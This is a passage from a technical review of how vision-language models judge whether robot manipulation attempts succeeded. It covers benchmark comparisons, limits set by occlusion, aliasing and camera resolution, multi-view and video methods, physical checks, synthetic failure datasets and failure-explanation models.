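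Chen compared RoboJev with its base model on identical images:

| Test | Attempts | RoboJev | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arms, balanced accuracy | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| SO-101 arms, two tasks left out of the robot training, balanced accuracy | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Unseen labs and robots, balanced accuracy | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Unseen labs and robots, AUROC | 459 | 0.890 | 0.900 |

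The 7-point gain on the SO-101 arms is very unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the 268 attempts involved tasks that RoboJev had trained on, in the same physical setup. On the two new tasks, its lead was one attempt out of 80. In labs and on robots it hadn't seen, it was slightly behind, though that difference could be due to chance.

RoboJev therefore seems to have learned a lot about particular tasks and setups, and little about recognizing success in general. The penalty probably kept performance from falling further on unseen robots, where a version without it had an AUROC of 0.847. However, Chen trained each version only once.

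Fine-tuning can still be worthwhile for a team that has labeled attempts from its own robot and plans to keep using that robot. The team should compare the tuned judge with the untuned model on new recordings and set its own threshold for success. RoboJev's probabilities were accurate on the SO-101 arms but often too low on unfamiliar robots, where the average gap between predicted and actual success rates rose from 3 to 15 percentage points.

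Even these figures may be slightly too high, because Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the model. On videos from the wider robotics community, RoboJev correctly judged 93.3% of 135 attempts. But the person labeling those videos had started with 200 and couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in the other 65.

### Newer models and missing force data

FailBench didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Chen tested several of them, but gave them only four frames from one camera. GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on the 268 SO-101 attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 91.9%. FailBench also draws on ArmnetBench, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78 with video from three cameras.

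This large apparent improvement may partly reflect the different attempts used in the two tests. FailBench's selection included only attempts by the most successful policy, whose failures may be harder to spot. On unseen labs and robots, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.9%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on the 120 attempts that FailBench took from the same collection. The newer models' lower scores aren't evidence that judges have become worse, because those models had fewer frames and the selections of attempts again differed. Running the newer models on FailBench with full video would give a proper comparison.

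Clutter, like contact, can make an attempt hard for recent judges to assess. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) asked models including Gemini 3.1 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to watch simulated robots pick objects from crowded scenes and classify each attempt as a success or one of four kinds of failure. The models struggled to do this reliably. Some of the difficulty may come from choosing among five outcomes instead of answering yes or no, but reaching for the wrong object also became a dominant failure as the scenes became more crowded.

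FailBench also leaves out force and sound, although four of its sources recorded at least one of them. Force readings could help with tasks like peg insertion, where the images are least informative. Navasardyan and colleagues haven't tested whether adding those recordings would raise the scores on assembly.

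## When the camera cannot show whether the task succeeded

Some recordings, like the community videos that Chen's labeler couldn't judge, don't show whether the robot succeeded, so a better labeler couldn't judge them either.

One cause is occlusion, where something blocks the camera's view of the result. *Towards Exploratory and Focused Manipulation with Bimanual Active Perception* (2026) includes a task where a robot hangs a cup on a rack. The cup in the robot's hand blocks the view of the rack, so a picture taken then can't show whether the cup is on its hook. The view often clears once the gripper lets go and backs away, but a cup deep inside a cupboard may stay out of sight.

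In perceptual aliasing, a success and a failure look the same even when nothing blocks the camera's view. Suppose a plug has a latch that catches inside the socket once the plug is fully in. If the plug stops 2 mm short, the latch doesn't catch and the plug will eventually work loose, but from across the table it looks fully inserted.

In a delayed failure, the result is good when the robot checks it and bad soon after. A robot might place the fourth block on a stack, open its gripper and take a picture of four stacked blocks. Two seconds later, the stack falls. The judge's verdict was correct for the picture, but the success criterion should have included how long the stack had to stand.

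### Why a better model can't help

Let $s_1$ be the state with the plug latched and $s_2$ the state with the plug 2 mm short. Let $h(s)$ be the observation the judge receives in state $s$, and let $y(s)$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The states are aliased if

$$h(s_1) = h(s_2) \quad \text{but} \quad y(s_1) = 1,\; y(s_2) = 0$$

A judge $J$ is a function of the observation, so

$$J(h(s_1)) = J(h(s_2))$$

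The judge $J$ gives both plugs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them, whatever its size, training or prompt. Guessing at random doesn't help either. If the judge answers "success" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ on the latched plug and $1-p$ on the unlatched one, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50.

Camera noise makes every picture slightly different, but the argument still applies if both states produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. A judge is also limited when only some failures look exactly like successes. If 30% do, a judge that passes every success can catch at most 70% of failures, so its balanced accuracy can't exceed 0.85.

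The robot therefore has to gather more evidence by using another camera, recording more of the attempt, or acting on the object and observing what happens. Until it does, it should report the outcome as "unknown."

Some mistakes on difficult pictures have causes other than aliasing. Pacaud and colleagues found that their Guardian model detected 96% of failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the object ended up in the wrong state or place. In one mistake, which a better model might avoid, Guardian detected that a pot had moved to the right-hand burner but not that the pot was above the burner rather than below it.

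Pacaud and colleagues also had a person review Guardian's reasoning on 300 attempts. On the three test sets, 68 to 93% of its wrong verdicts began with a wrong description of the images. The review didn't measure how often the images contained enough evidence for a correct description. A developer could check this by asking careful people to judge the same images. If they can't tell whether the task succeeded either, the developer probably needs to change the camera setup before changing the model.

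### Less than one pixel

Resolution can produce aliasing too. Suppose a camera's picture covers 80 cm of a workbench, and the software shrinks it to 224 pixels across before passing it to the judge. Each pixel then covers

$$\frac{800 \text{ mm}}{224} \approx 3.6 \text{ mm}$$

A peg that stops 2 mm short of its seat is out of place by only 0.56 pixels.

| Picture | Width of one pixel | Size of a 2 mm gap |
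|---|---|---|
| 80 cm scene, 224 pixels across | 3.6 mm | 0.6 pixels |
| 80 cm scene, 448 pixels across | 1.8 mm | 1.1 pixels |
| 80 cm scene, 1,920 pixels across | 0.42 mm | 4.8 pixels |
| 10 cm close-up, 224 pixels across | 0.45 mm | 4.5 pixels |

Guardian uses images 448 pixels across, and even in those images the gap would be about one pixel wide. A half-pixel shift slightly changes the brightness along the peg's edge, but so does a small change in lighting or a nudge to the camera.

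Cropping restores detail only if the software crops the original picture, because enlarging part of a picture already shrunk to 224 pixels adds no detail. Graesser and Xu report that letting Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 zoom in and run code raised its accuracy at reading gauges and other instruments from 86% to 93%. They turned this feature off for their success-detection tests, so its value there is unknown.

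The camera's angle can matter more than its resolution. If the peg goes straight down and the camera is directly overhead, a 2 mm gap leaves the peg slightly closer to the camera but hardly changes its position in the picture. A camera at the side would show the gap much more clearly.

### Adding cameras

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a task in which a robot has to move an orange pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, next to a blue bowl. Confirming success requires more than one camera, because no single view contains enough information.

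The judge needs a rule for combining the views. A majority vote works badly when only one of three cameras shows the problem clearly, because the other two can outvote it. A safer method is to split the success criterion into conditions, such as "the pack is on the shelf" and "the pack is next to the blue bowl." The judge then decides whether each view confirms each condition, contradicts it or doesn't show it. The attempt passes only if each condition is confirmed by at least one view and contradicted by none. This rule would have stopped Gemma from passing the attempt in which the grapes looked held from one camera but two others showed them lying on the table.

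The rule will also reject more good attempts. If each of three cameras makes a success look like a failure 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the judge will reject about 14% of successes ($1-0.95^3$). So when the views conflict, the robot should look again before it redoes the task. The pictures also have to come from the same moment, or a moving object could appear in two places.

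Pacaud and colleagues measured the effect of extra views on judging execution:

| Views | Start and end images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One | Combined into one picture | 69% |
| One | Separate | 72% |
| Several | Combined into one picture | 74% |
| Several | Separate | 83% |

Extra cameras helped much more when the model received each picture separately than when the views were combined into one. Pacaud and colleagues blame visual clutter in the combined pictures. Lost resolution could also contribute, since four views sharing a 448-pixel-wide picture would each be only 224 pixels across. The averages include test sets filmed with a single camera, where training on several views may also have helped, so the 11-point gain with separate pictures may not all come from extra evidence.

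Graesser and Xu also report results for one camera view and for several, but the two tests used different examples, so their results can't show what the added cameras contributed.

Adding cameras doesn't help if none of them can show the decisive detail. The assembly attempts in FailBench were filmed from two fixed views and one on the wrist, yet Navasardyan and colleagues found that every detector performed close to chance on them. Cameras can also share a blind spot. In *Vision in Action* (2025), a robot reaches for a cup deep inside a shelf, where the upper tiers block the view from its wrist cameras.

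### Using video instead of the last frame

Video can show what happened before the gripper blocked the view. If an apple falls to the floor on its way to a bowl, earlier frames show the fall even if the arm hides the bowl at the end. Chen's judge also did better with ten frames than with only the last one.

But video only helps if the two outcomes look different at some point in the recording. If a latched plug and a loose one look the same in every frame, the recording has the same aliasing problem as a single picture, and adding frames does not help the robot tell them apart.

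A long video also contains many frames that don't help, so some systems select a few. *KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) measures how much the picture moves from one frame to the next and chooses up to eight frames where the motion peaks. If there are too few peaks, it adds evenly spaced frames. It then labels the objects in each frame, estimates their rough depth and draws a simple overhead map. A VLM receives the frames and maps along with text describing the robot and scene.

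On simulated attempts from the RoboFAC dataset, this raised failure-detection accuracy from 52% to 88%. On real robots, accuracy rose only from 83% to 84%, little better than the roughly 80% that always answering "failure" would achieve. The baseline model also received selected frames, so these gains don't measure the benefit of choosing frames well. In a separate test on real attempts, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues replaced the selected frames with evenly spaced ones. Performance across their questions fell, especially on questions about when and where the failure first became visible.

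Choosing frames by motion works better for detecting a dropped cup than a plug that stops 2 mm short. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss failures that are very brief or involve little motion. It may also skip the final, motionless frame, so a completion check should always include that frame. The overhead map flattens height, so it is a poor guide to whether a peg is fully inserted.

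Measures of progress can hide the same problem. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* describes how Gemini Robotics ER 2 assigns a video to one of five progress brackets, the highest being 80–100%. A plug that needs to travel 18 mm and stops 2 mm short is 89% of the way in, so even a correct classification would put it in the same bracket as a fully inserted plug.

Video also takes longer to process. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* tested success detection in real time by giving models five frames per second and scoring the latest available answer at each frame. If a model takes two seconds to answer, its answer describes the scene from at least ten frames earlier, and a cup that was upright then may have since tipped over. In these tests, slow models' answers quickly went out of date. Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 is about as precise as much larger models at finding key moments, and four times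 as fast.

A longer task can fail if the robot judges too early or too late that a step is finished. In tests on multi-step tasks, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* classed ending a subtask too soon or too late as a success-detection error. These errors accounted for 4 percentage points of the 22% failure rate when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 directed the robot, and 6 points of the 44.5% rate when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. With both models, planning errors and failed actions were each more common.

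### Moving the camera to look

A robot with a camera on its wrist can move the camera closer. If the view narrows from 80 cm to 10 cm across, a 2 mm gap grows from 0.6 to 4.5 pixels at the same resolution. The robot can also look from the side, where the gap is easier to see.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) gives an example of this kind of inspection, though before a grasp rather than after a task. An agent with only a wrist camera had to put seven cubes and blocks in a bin. Its first picture cut off part of the table, so it moved the camera 20 cm toward the robot for a better overview. It then hovered low over each object for a close-up before grasping it. For one Rubik's cube, the close-up changed the measured angle from 69.9° to −51.6°. A cube's outline repeats every quarter turn, so the correction was 31.5°, and an error that large can spoil a grasp.

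After placing an object, the robot has to release it and back away before the wrist camera can get a useful view. That takes time, and the arm needs a safe path to the viewing position. The survey *Active Visual Perception* (2025) also lists collisions and limited reach among the drawbacks. The robot can also move whatever blocks the view, but that can change the scene it is trying to check. If the robot lifts a cup to look behind it, it has to put the cup back and check it again.

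A camera on a movable head can sometimes look where the wrist camera can't. In one *Vision in Action* task, the robot had to open a bag and move its head to see inside. Studies like this one concern robots that look around to do a task, so they don't measure how much a second look improves the robot's final judgment of whether it succeeded. A second look should help a lot when the view is blocked or the visible gap is small, but not at all when the latch is inside a socket.

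### Testing the result by touch

A gentle tug can separate two plugs that look the same. If $f(s,a)$ is the state after the robot performs action $a$ in state $s$, a useful test makes the next observations differ:

$$h(f(s_1,a)) \neq h(f(s_2,a))$$

Suppose an unlatched plug slides out under a 3 N pull, while a latched one can safely withstand 30 N. The robot could pull with 8 N for half a second and accept the plug if it moves less than 1 mm. It can measure the movement with a camera or from the arm's position, and use force sensing to confirm that it pulled with 8 N. Without that confirmation, an unlatched plug might appear to pass the test because the gripper had slipped off it.

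The developer has to set the pulling force using known good and bad plugs, because too weak a pull leaves a loose plug in place and too strong a pull can damage a good connection. Even at the right force, the test can miss a plug that has jammed at an angle, since a jammed plug may resist as firmly as a latched one. Checking the plug's height would catch some of these cases.

Sometimes checking whether the object works is a more reliable test. *Towards Exploratory and Focused Manipulation with Bimanual Active Perception* includes a task in which the robot plugs a USB light into a charger. If the charger has power and the light works, the light coming on is better evidence of contact than a close-up of the port, though it doesn't show that the plug will stay in.

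Touch is a poor way to check a stack of blocks or a full cup, because it could topple the stack or spill the cup. A robot that tests something by touch should check the final state again afterward.

### Waiting before the final check

If a stack might fall, the robot can open its gripper, back away and wait. It should compare pictures from the start and end of the wait, because a stack that is still leaning or sliding may be about to fall.

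Developers can use recorded failures to choose the waiting time. Suppose that of 100 stacks that fell in testing, 80 fell within one second, 95 within five seconds and 99 within 20 seconds. A robot that waited five seconds would miss 5% of those failures, and one that waited 20 seconds would miss 1%. Over 50 placements, the shorter wait adds about 4 minutes and the longer one about 17.

Waiting to see whether a stack stays up delays the robot, but it can avoid much of this delay by working elsewhere and checking the stack later, provided nothing else depends on the stack in the meantime. Waiting won't reveal that a plug is loose if the plug stays put until someone pulls the cable. Nor will it show that the arm is going to knock over a stable stack during its next task. If the whole arrangement has to survive until the robot finishes, the robot has to check it after making its last movement.

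## Making failure examples to train detectors

Supervised failure detectors need labeled failures, but robot datasets contain few. Teams usually record demonstrations for policies to imitate, so they keep the attempts worth copying. Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million real robot demonstrations, is typical. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) gave the top score to every demonstration they took from it, because all of them had succeeded. Some runtime monitors avoid the shortage by training only on successes.

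### Recording real failures

The most direct method is to run a policy and record what goes wrong. Pacaud and colleagues did this for part of UR5-Fail, their dataset of attempts by a real UR5 robot arm. They ran a policy on 16 tasks, photographed the scene with three cameras before and after each subtask, and labeled the results by hand. This produced 140 execution examples, including both successes and failures.

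Collecting thousands of failures by running a robot would take a long time. If a policy fails 10% of the time and each attempt takes a minute, including resetting the scene, 1,000 failures take 10,000 attempts, or about 167 hours. A better policy fails less often, so collecting the same number takes longer. Some failures also break objects or damage the robot, and the collection will mostly contain the mistakes that one policy tends to make.

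A person can instead steer the arm by remote control and make mistakes on purpose, which is how RoboFail was made. The team can then choose which failures to record, including rare ones. But someone pretending to miss a cup may not move like a policy that has misjudged the cup's position. For this reason, Pacaud and colleagues consider failures from a running policy more realistic.

### Breaking simulated successes

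In a simulator, a program can make the mistakes. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, wrote one called FailGen. It starts with scripts that complete tasks in RLBench, a robot simulator. Each script moves the arm through a series of keyframes, such as the pose in which it grasps an object. FailGen goes through the keyframes and tries seven kinds of change:

| Failure | What FailGen changes |
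|---|---|
| Missed grasp | Leaves out the command to close the gripper |
| Slip | Opens the gripper soon after it closes |
| Wrong position | Shifts a keyframe |
| Wrong rotation | Turns a keyframe |
| Missing rotation | Prevents the gripper from turning |
| Wrong order | Runs a keyframe too early |
| Wrong object | Repeats the motion on a different object |

The simulator's success check shows which changes make the task fail. Because FailGen made the change, it can also fill in a template that explains the failure, such as "The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle." Duan and colleagues used the resulting examples to fine-tune a VLM called AHA. They mixed in about 765,000 general image questions and answers so the model would keep its other abilities.

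Pacaud and colleagues made the simulated half of Guardian's training data in a similar way, by altering one subtask in a successful attempt. To check whether their failures were realistic, they ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks and classified three failures from each by hand. The mix of failure types was similar to the one they had generated. That is good evidence that they chose the right types, but it doesn't show that a generated missed grasp looks like one made by a policy.

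### Turning real successes into failures

Simulated images look different from real ones, but researchers can't rerun a recorded real attempt with a shifted grasp to make it fail. Pacaud and colleagues considered using image-editing models to draw failures but decided that the results were too physically unreliable. Instead, they made failure examples from unedited real images. In some examples, a language model rewrote the instruction so that it no longer matched the images. In others, they kept the instruction and replaced the final image with a copy of the first, as if the robot had achieved nothing.

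*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) made all its failure examples by pairing successful videos with a different instruction of the same type. A video of a robot lifting a red block, for example, might come with "lift the blue block." Half the examples kept the correct instruction. The videos came from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 34 tasks and about 150 demonstrations of each. A second set of 6,000 training examples came from DROID, a collection of real demonstrations.

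A mismatched instruction can be partly right, so Lee and colleagues graded each example from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit because the robot moved the pepper. "Clean the pot on the stove" gets 1. They made further examples by cutting successful videos short and keeping the original instruction. A VLM then checked every grade against written criteria and discarded examples that didn't fit. The dataset reached 54,135 examples after they added natural attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies.

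In simulated trials, policies learned faster from a judge trained to predict progress than from one trained to predict only success or failure.

### Failures that come with a correction

Some datasets pair each failure with a fix, because a robot that has missed a block needs a direction to move in. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) does this for picking up, pushing and stacking cubes in simulation. It uses three kinds of failure: a shifted position, a wrong rotation and an arm that stops moving for a while.

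Suppose the arm should pass through poses A, B, C and D. FailSafe replaces B with a slightly wrong pose, B′, and runs the task. If the task fails, FailSafe picks a point on the faulty path and calculates the movement from there to a point on the correct path. It then replays the attempt with that movement added and keeps the example only if the task now succeeds.

Requiring a real failure also affects the mix of examples in the dataset. For picking up a cube, it contains 10,575 examples of a shift along one horizontal axis but only 60 of a rotation about the same axis, presumably because a slightly tilted gripper can still pick up a cube.

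Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis*, used a world model, which predicts the video that should follow from a robot's actions, to turn real demonstrations into failure examples. Their system, Dream2Fix, takes the actions from a successful attempt and alters them around the moment of the grasp. It shifts the gripper sideways, or makes it close late, weakly or not at all. The world model then generates a video of the altered attempt, and the correction is the reverse of the alteration. Automatic checks rejected 41.9% of the videos, for example because the arm moved in ways its joints don't allow, leaving more than 120,000 examples.

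World models are also trained on few failures, so they may be bad at predicting what a missed grasp looks like. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes further training on altered actions to address this. No real video shows what those actions would have caused, so the method rewards predictions that follow the commanded action and look physically plausible.

### How well the detectors score

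The table gives accuracy for four detectors trained on these datasets. Guardian's figures average its scores on plans and executions.

| Detector | Training data | Own test set | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA-13B | 49,000 examples, 79 simulated tasks | 70% | 100% in another simulator, 64% on RoboFail |
| Guardian | About 31,000 examples, simulated and real | 85% simulated, 88% real | 78% on RoboFail, 83% on UR5-Fail |
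| I-FailSense | About 5,100 demonstrations, 34 simulated tasks | 91% | 89% of AHA-style failures, 56 to 62% on real DROID attempts |
| FailSafe-VLM | 131,000 failures and 56,000 successes, 3 simulated tasks | 91% | None reported |

Several of these scores are less informative than they seem. Duan and colleagues describe AHA's training data as failure examples, and if the test sets are similar, a detector could score 100% by always answering that the robot failed. The RoboFail scores also aren't directly comparable between papers. GPT-4o scored 55% in Duan and colleagues' test and 80% on RoboFail's executions in Pacaud and colleagues' test, so the two teams must have run the test differently.

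I-FailSense's 89% comes from a test on 400 failures and no successes, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The DROID results suggest the detector would have raised many. Its published scores imply that, with two camera views and no real training data, it caught 92% of the failures on DROID but passed only 32% of the successes. It may output "failure" whenever the images are unfamiliar. After Grislain and colleagues trained part of the detector on DROID, its accuracy rose to 74%, about the same as the 75% of an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

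About 76% of the examples in FailSafe-VLM's test set were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored about 76%. That is higher than GPT-4o's 70% and about 15 points below FailSafe-VLM's 91%. The test used the same three tasks and simulator as the training data, with the objects in new positions.

### One pick, three failures

Suppose a robot has successfully picked up a red block, with a blue block nearby. The attempt lasts ten seconds, and the gripper closes after five. Three of the methods would turn it into these failures:

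| Method | What changes | Label | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the grasp, in simulation | The gripper closes 3 cm too far left | Failure, wrong position, move 3 cm right | The arm goes smoothly to the wrong place, then lifts nothing |
| Change the instruction | "Pick up the red block" becomes "pick up the blue block" | Failure, wrong object | The motion is a flawless demonstration, and the new wording may be unusual |
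| Cut the video | The recording ends at six seconds | About 2 out of 5 | The video is short and ends in the middle of a movement |

All three labels are correct, but none of the examples looks like a real miss, where the policy may hover over the block, knock it away or try again until time runs out. Examples made the same way also share other features, which a detector can learn instead of the signs of failure.

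### Learning the trace instead of the failure

Guardian's copied images are the easiest to recognize as artificial. Two real photographs always differ slightly, and the arm has usually moved between them. When the final image is an exact copy of the first, a detector can spot the failure by subtracting one image from the other, without learning anything about the task. This shortcut may have contributed to Guardian's near-perfect detection of failures in which nothing had changed.

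The traces in Dream2Fix's generated failures are less obvious. Li and colleagues found that some joint moved unusually fast in 22% of the generated failure videos and 11% of the videos of real successes. They consider the difference acceptable, but a detector trained on both could treat jerky motion as a sign of failure.

In the extreme case, every failure in the training data has a trace and no success does. A detector that looks only for the trace would score 100% on a test set made the same way. Real failures don't have the trace, so the detector would label them all successes, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.50.

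Dream2Fix's results look like a milder version of this:

| Model | Generated test set | 100 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 57% | 93% |
| The same model after training on Dream2Fix | 95% | 82% |

Training raised accuracy by 38 points on generated videos and lowered it by 11 on real ones. This doesn't prove that the model learned a trace, because the real attempts also differed in their tasks and surroundings. Li and colleagues also call the real set a failure test set, so the scores may mostly measure the share of failures caught. But Navasardyan and colleagues also found that specialist detectors did no better than their base models outside their own data.

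Lee and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on different parts of their data and measured how far its grades were from the correct ones, on the five-point scale:

| Training data | Average error, whole benchmark | Average error, natural attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without cut videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any constructed failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

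Training on constructed failures raised the judge's overall score a lot but barely changed its score on natural attempts. Lee and colleagues conclude that constructed failures help the judge with a wider range of robots and scenes, since the natural attempts all come from one type of robot. That could well be true, but the benchmark results can't confirm it, because every failure outside the natural attempts is also constructed. A judge that had learned to recognize traces of the construction would improve in the same way.

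### Splits and controls that expose the trace

A random split between training and test data won't reveal the problem, because both parts contain the same traces of editing. It can also put a successful video in one part and its altered copy in the other. Keeping all versions of a demonstration in the same part fixes the second problem but not the first. Testing on new tasks, as Duan and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did, doesn't fix the first problem either, because cut videos of new tasks still contain those traces.

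The training and test sets should contain failures made by different methods. For example, a developer can train a detector on shifted grasps and changed instructions, then test it on cut videos or, better, on natural failures from a running policy. If accuracy drops sharply, the detector has probably learned to recognize how the training failures were made.

Another useful check is to give a detector only the instructions and hide the evidence. If it still beats guessing, the wording reveals the answer. Grislain and colleagues' method should do well on this test, because they drew the wrong instructions from the same pool as the right ones. Instructions newly written by a language model are more likely to reveal the answer. A similar test for copied images is to classify the examples using only pixel differences.

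The developer can then remove the trace by giving it to successes too:

- If a language model wrote the wrong instructions, it should also reword the right ones.
- If a world model generated the failures, it should also generate successes from the unaltered actions.
- If the failures contain a sudden deviation, some successes should contain one as well. FailSafe already produces suitable attempts when it tests its corrections, because the arm goes off course, recovers and finishes the task.
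- If a failure needs an unchanged final image, a slightly later photograph of the untouched scene is better than a copy.

### What constructed failures do well

Constructed failures still have two advantages over recorded ones. A program can produce thousands of examples of a mistake that a policy makes once a month, and it can label each one exactly. A person watching a missed grasp can see that the gripper was too far left, but FailGen and FailSafe record which pose they changed and by how much.

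Exact labels seem to help most with proposing fixes. On the real attempts, Dream2Fix was worse than its base model at detecting failure, but its proposed fixes were more accurate. They scored 0.47 for accuracy, compared with 0.18 for the base model and 0.37 for Gemini 3 Flash. When a robot carried out the fixes on 50 real failures, it recovered from 23 with Dream2Fix and 18 with Gemini 3 Flash, a difference that could be chance.

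Combining different construction methods also seems to work better than relying on one. Pacaud and colleagues trained the same VLM on their simulated failures, on their edited real ones, and on both:

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Edited real only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

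RoboVQA is a set of recordings of a robot and of people doing everyday tasks. On UR5-Fail, neither source of training data helped on its own, but together they added 10 points. This may be because a detector trained on failures made in two different ways can't rely on the traces left by either method. Some of the gain may also come from the combined set being larger. Pacaud and colleagues made the faulty plans in UR5-Fail with the same method as the training data. On the executions in UR5-Fail, which came from a real policy, GPT-4o matched Guardian's 77%.

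The best evidence for training detectors on constructed failures comes from a test on a physical robot. Pacaud and colleagues had a UR5 arm put food in a box, arrange fruit on plates and stack cups. In half the attempts, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for another. After each subtask, a VLM checked the result, and the robot could retry up to three times.

| Detector | Undisturbed attempts completed | Disturbed attempts completed |
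|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Untuned VLM | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Same VLM, trained on constructed failures | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian, which also reasons in writing | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Retrying explains some of the improvement, since even the untuned VLM helped when a person interfered. But the untuned VLM slightly lowered the success rate when no one interfered, which Pacaud and colleagues attribute to how poorly it tells success from failure. Training the same model on constructed failures raised total successes from 53 to 74 out of 120, with the same number of retries allowed.

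## Getting a model to explain what went wrong

To fix a failing robot, it helps to know whether the attempt failed, when it went wrong, what kind of failure it was and why it happened. The vial robot failed when its gripper closed. The failure was a position error, and it happened because the fingers closed a centimeter to one side of the vial. A model can get some of these answers right and others wrong, but papers often average the results into one "failure analysis" score.

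The question of why a task failed is also open-ended. The gripper may have been off target because somebody bumped the camera that morning, and a recording of the attempt wouldn't show that. In practice, researchers score a model's explanation against a cause that a person or a program has written down.

### REFLECT turned the recording into text

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, describe an early system in which the language model, GPT-4, never received an image. Other software first turned the recording into text:

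1. An object detector finds the objects in each color-and-depth image, and simple rules turn their positions into relations. An apple is "inside" a bowl if more than half of its measured points lie within the bowl's shape. Other models choose each object's state, such as "turned on," and the source of each loud sound from fixed lists.
2. The software keeps the moments when a relation or state changes, a sound starts or stops, or a subgoal ends. It writes each one as a line of text with a time.
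3. A shorter record keeps only what the robot observed at the end of each subgoal.
4. GPT-4 reads the short record and answers whether each subgoal succeeded. At the first "no," it receives the longer record up to that time and explains the failure. If every subgoal succeeded but the task failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

In one example, the robot has to boil water. At 0:44 it tries to put a pot on the stove, but its gripper is empty. The longer record has the sound of something dropping at 0:36, and GPT-4 correctly explains that the robot dropped the pot on the way.

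Liu and colleagues built the RoboFail dataset to test this system. Human raters compared each explanation with the labeled cause. The case counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Failures | Explanation right | Time right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, execution (43) | 88% | 96% |
| Simulated, planning (57) | 84% | 81% |
| Real, execution (16) | 69% | 94% |
| Real, planning (14) | 79% | 79% |

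Every case was a failure, so the results don't measure whether the system can tell failure from success. In the simulated cases, the simulator also supplied the true identity and state of every object, so only the real recordings tested the system's perception. On the real execution failures, the system correctly identified when the failure happened in 15 of 16 cases, but identified the cause in only 11. It identified the cause in 8 cases without sound, and in 1 when ordinary image captions replaced its own text.

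The design can't report a state or sound that isn't on its lists, and Liu and colleagues say it handles low-level control failures less well. A grasp that is slightly off may not change any of the recorded relations.

### Separate scores for separate questions

Newer systems usually give the images straight to a VLM. In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 60,000 question-and-answer pairs about simulated robot videos. The eight kinds of question range from naming the task to explaining the failure and suggesting a correction. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 79.1 out of 100, compared with 57.4 for GPT-4o.

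Despite that average, RoboFAC was slightly worse than the general-purpose models at detecting failure in real videos, though it was better at breaking down the task and proposing corrections. This weakness in detection fits its near-chance score in FailBench.

The wording of a question can also reveal that the task failed. One RoboFAC question asks the model to "explain in detail the reason for the task failure." A deployed robot gets no such hint, and *FAER* (2026), a benchmark of 16 VLMs, found that nearly all of them missed many failures. RoboFAC-7B instead labels almost every attempt a failure, so asking it to explain its verdicts would produce reasons for failures that never happened.

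*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for all four outputs. The team recorded 5,202 real attempts with a two-armed robot, most of them under human control. Annotators marked the time, subtask and type of each failure, and drew arrows and other symbols on the video to show the correction. A VLM turned these marks into a written reason, which people then checked. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 4,702 of the attempts to make ViFailback-8B, and tested it on 500 attempts.

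| Model | Failed or not | Moment | Subtask | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 47% | 14% | 41% | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 48% | 33% | 41% | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 90% | 31% | 10% | 37% | 52 |
| ViFailback-8B | 98% | 93% | 93% | 91% | 84 |

The first four columns show the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. The last shows an average grade out of 100 from GPT-4o. A correct reason would normally reveal which subtask failed and how, yet GPT-4o scored 59 for its reasons while naming the right subtask only 14% of the time, so it can't have explained 59% of the failures correctly. RoboBrain2.0-3B scored 41 for its reasons, although it chose the right type of failure only 19% of the time, and guessing among the four types would give about 25%. A plausible guess may therefore score close to 41.

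ViFailback-8B scores much higher on every question, but at least 17 of the 22 test tasks also appear in its training data. Most of the test attempts are failures, which makes its detection score less impressive than it looks. Its verdicts were much less reliable in FailBench, and its explanations may also get worse on other robots.

A model also does worse when it has to work through the questions in order. ViFailback-8B chose the right corrective movement 96% of the time when the question included the key moment, but scored 65% when it first had to detect and locate the failure. Part of that drop may be because the harder version required a written answer.

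### Learning from a few written explanations

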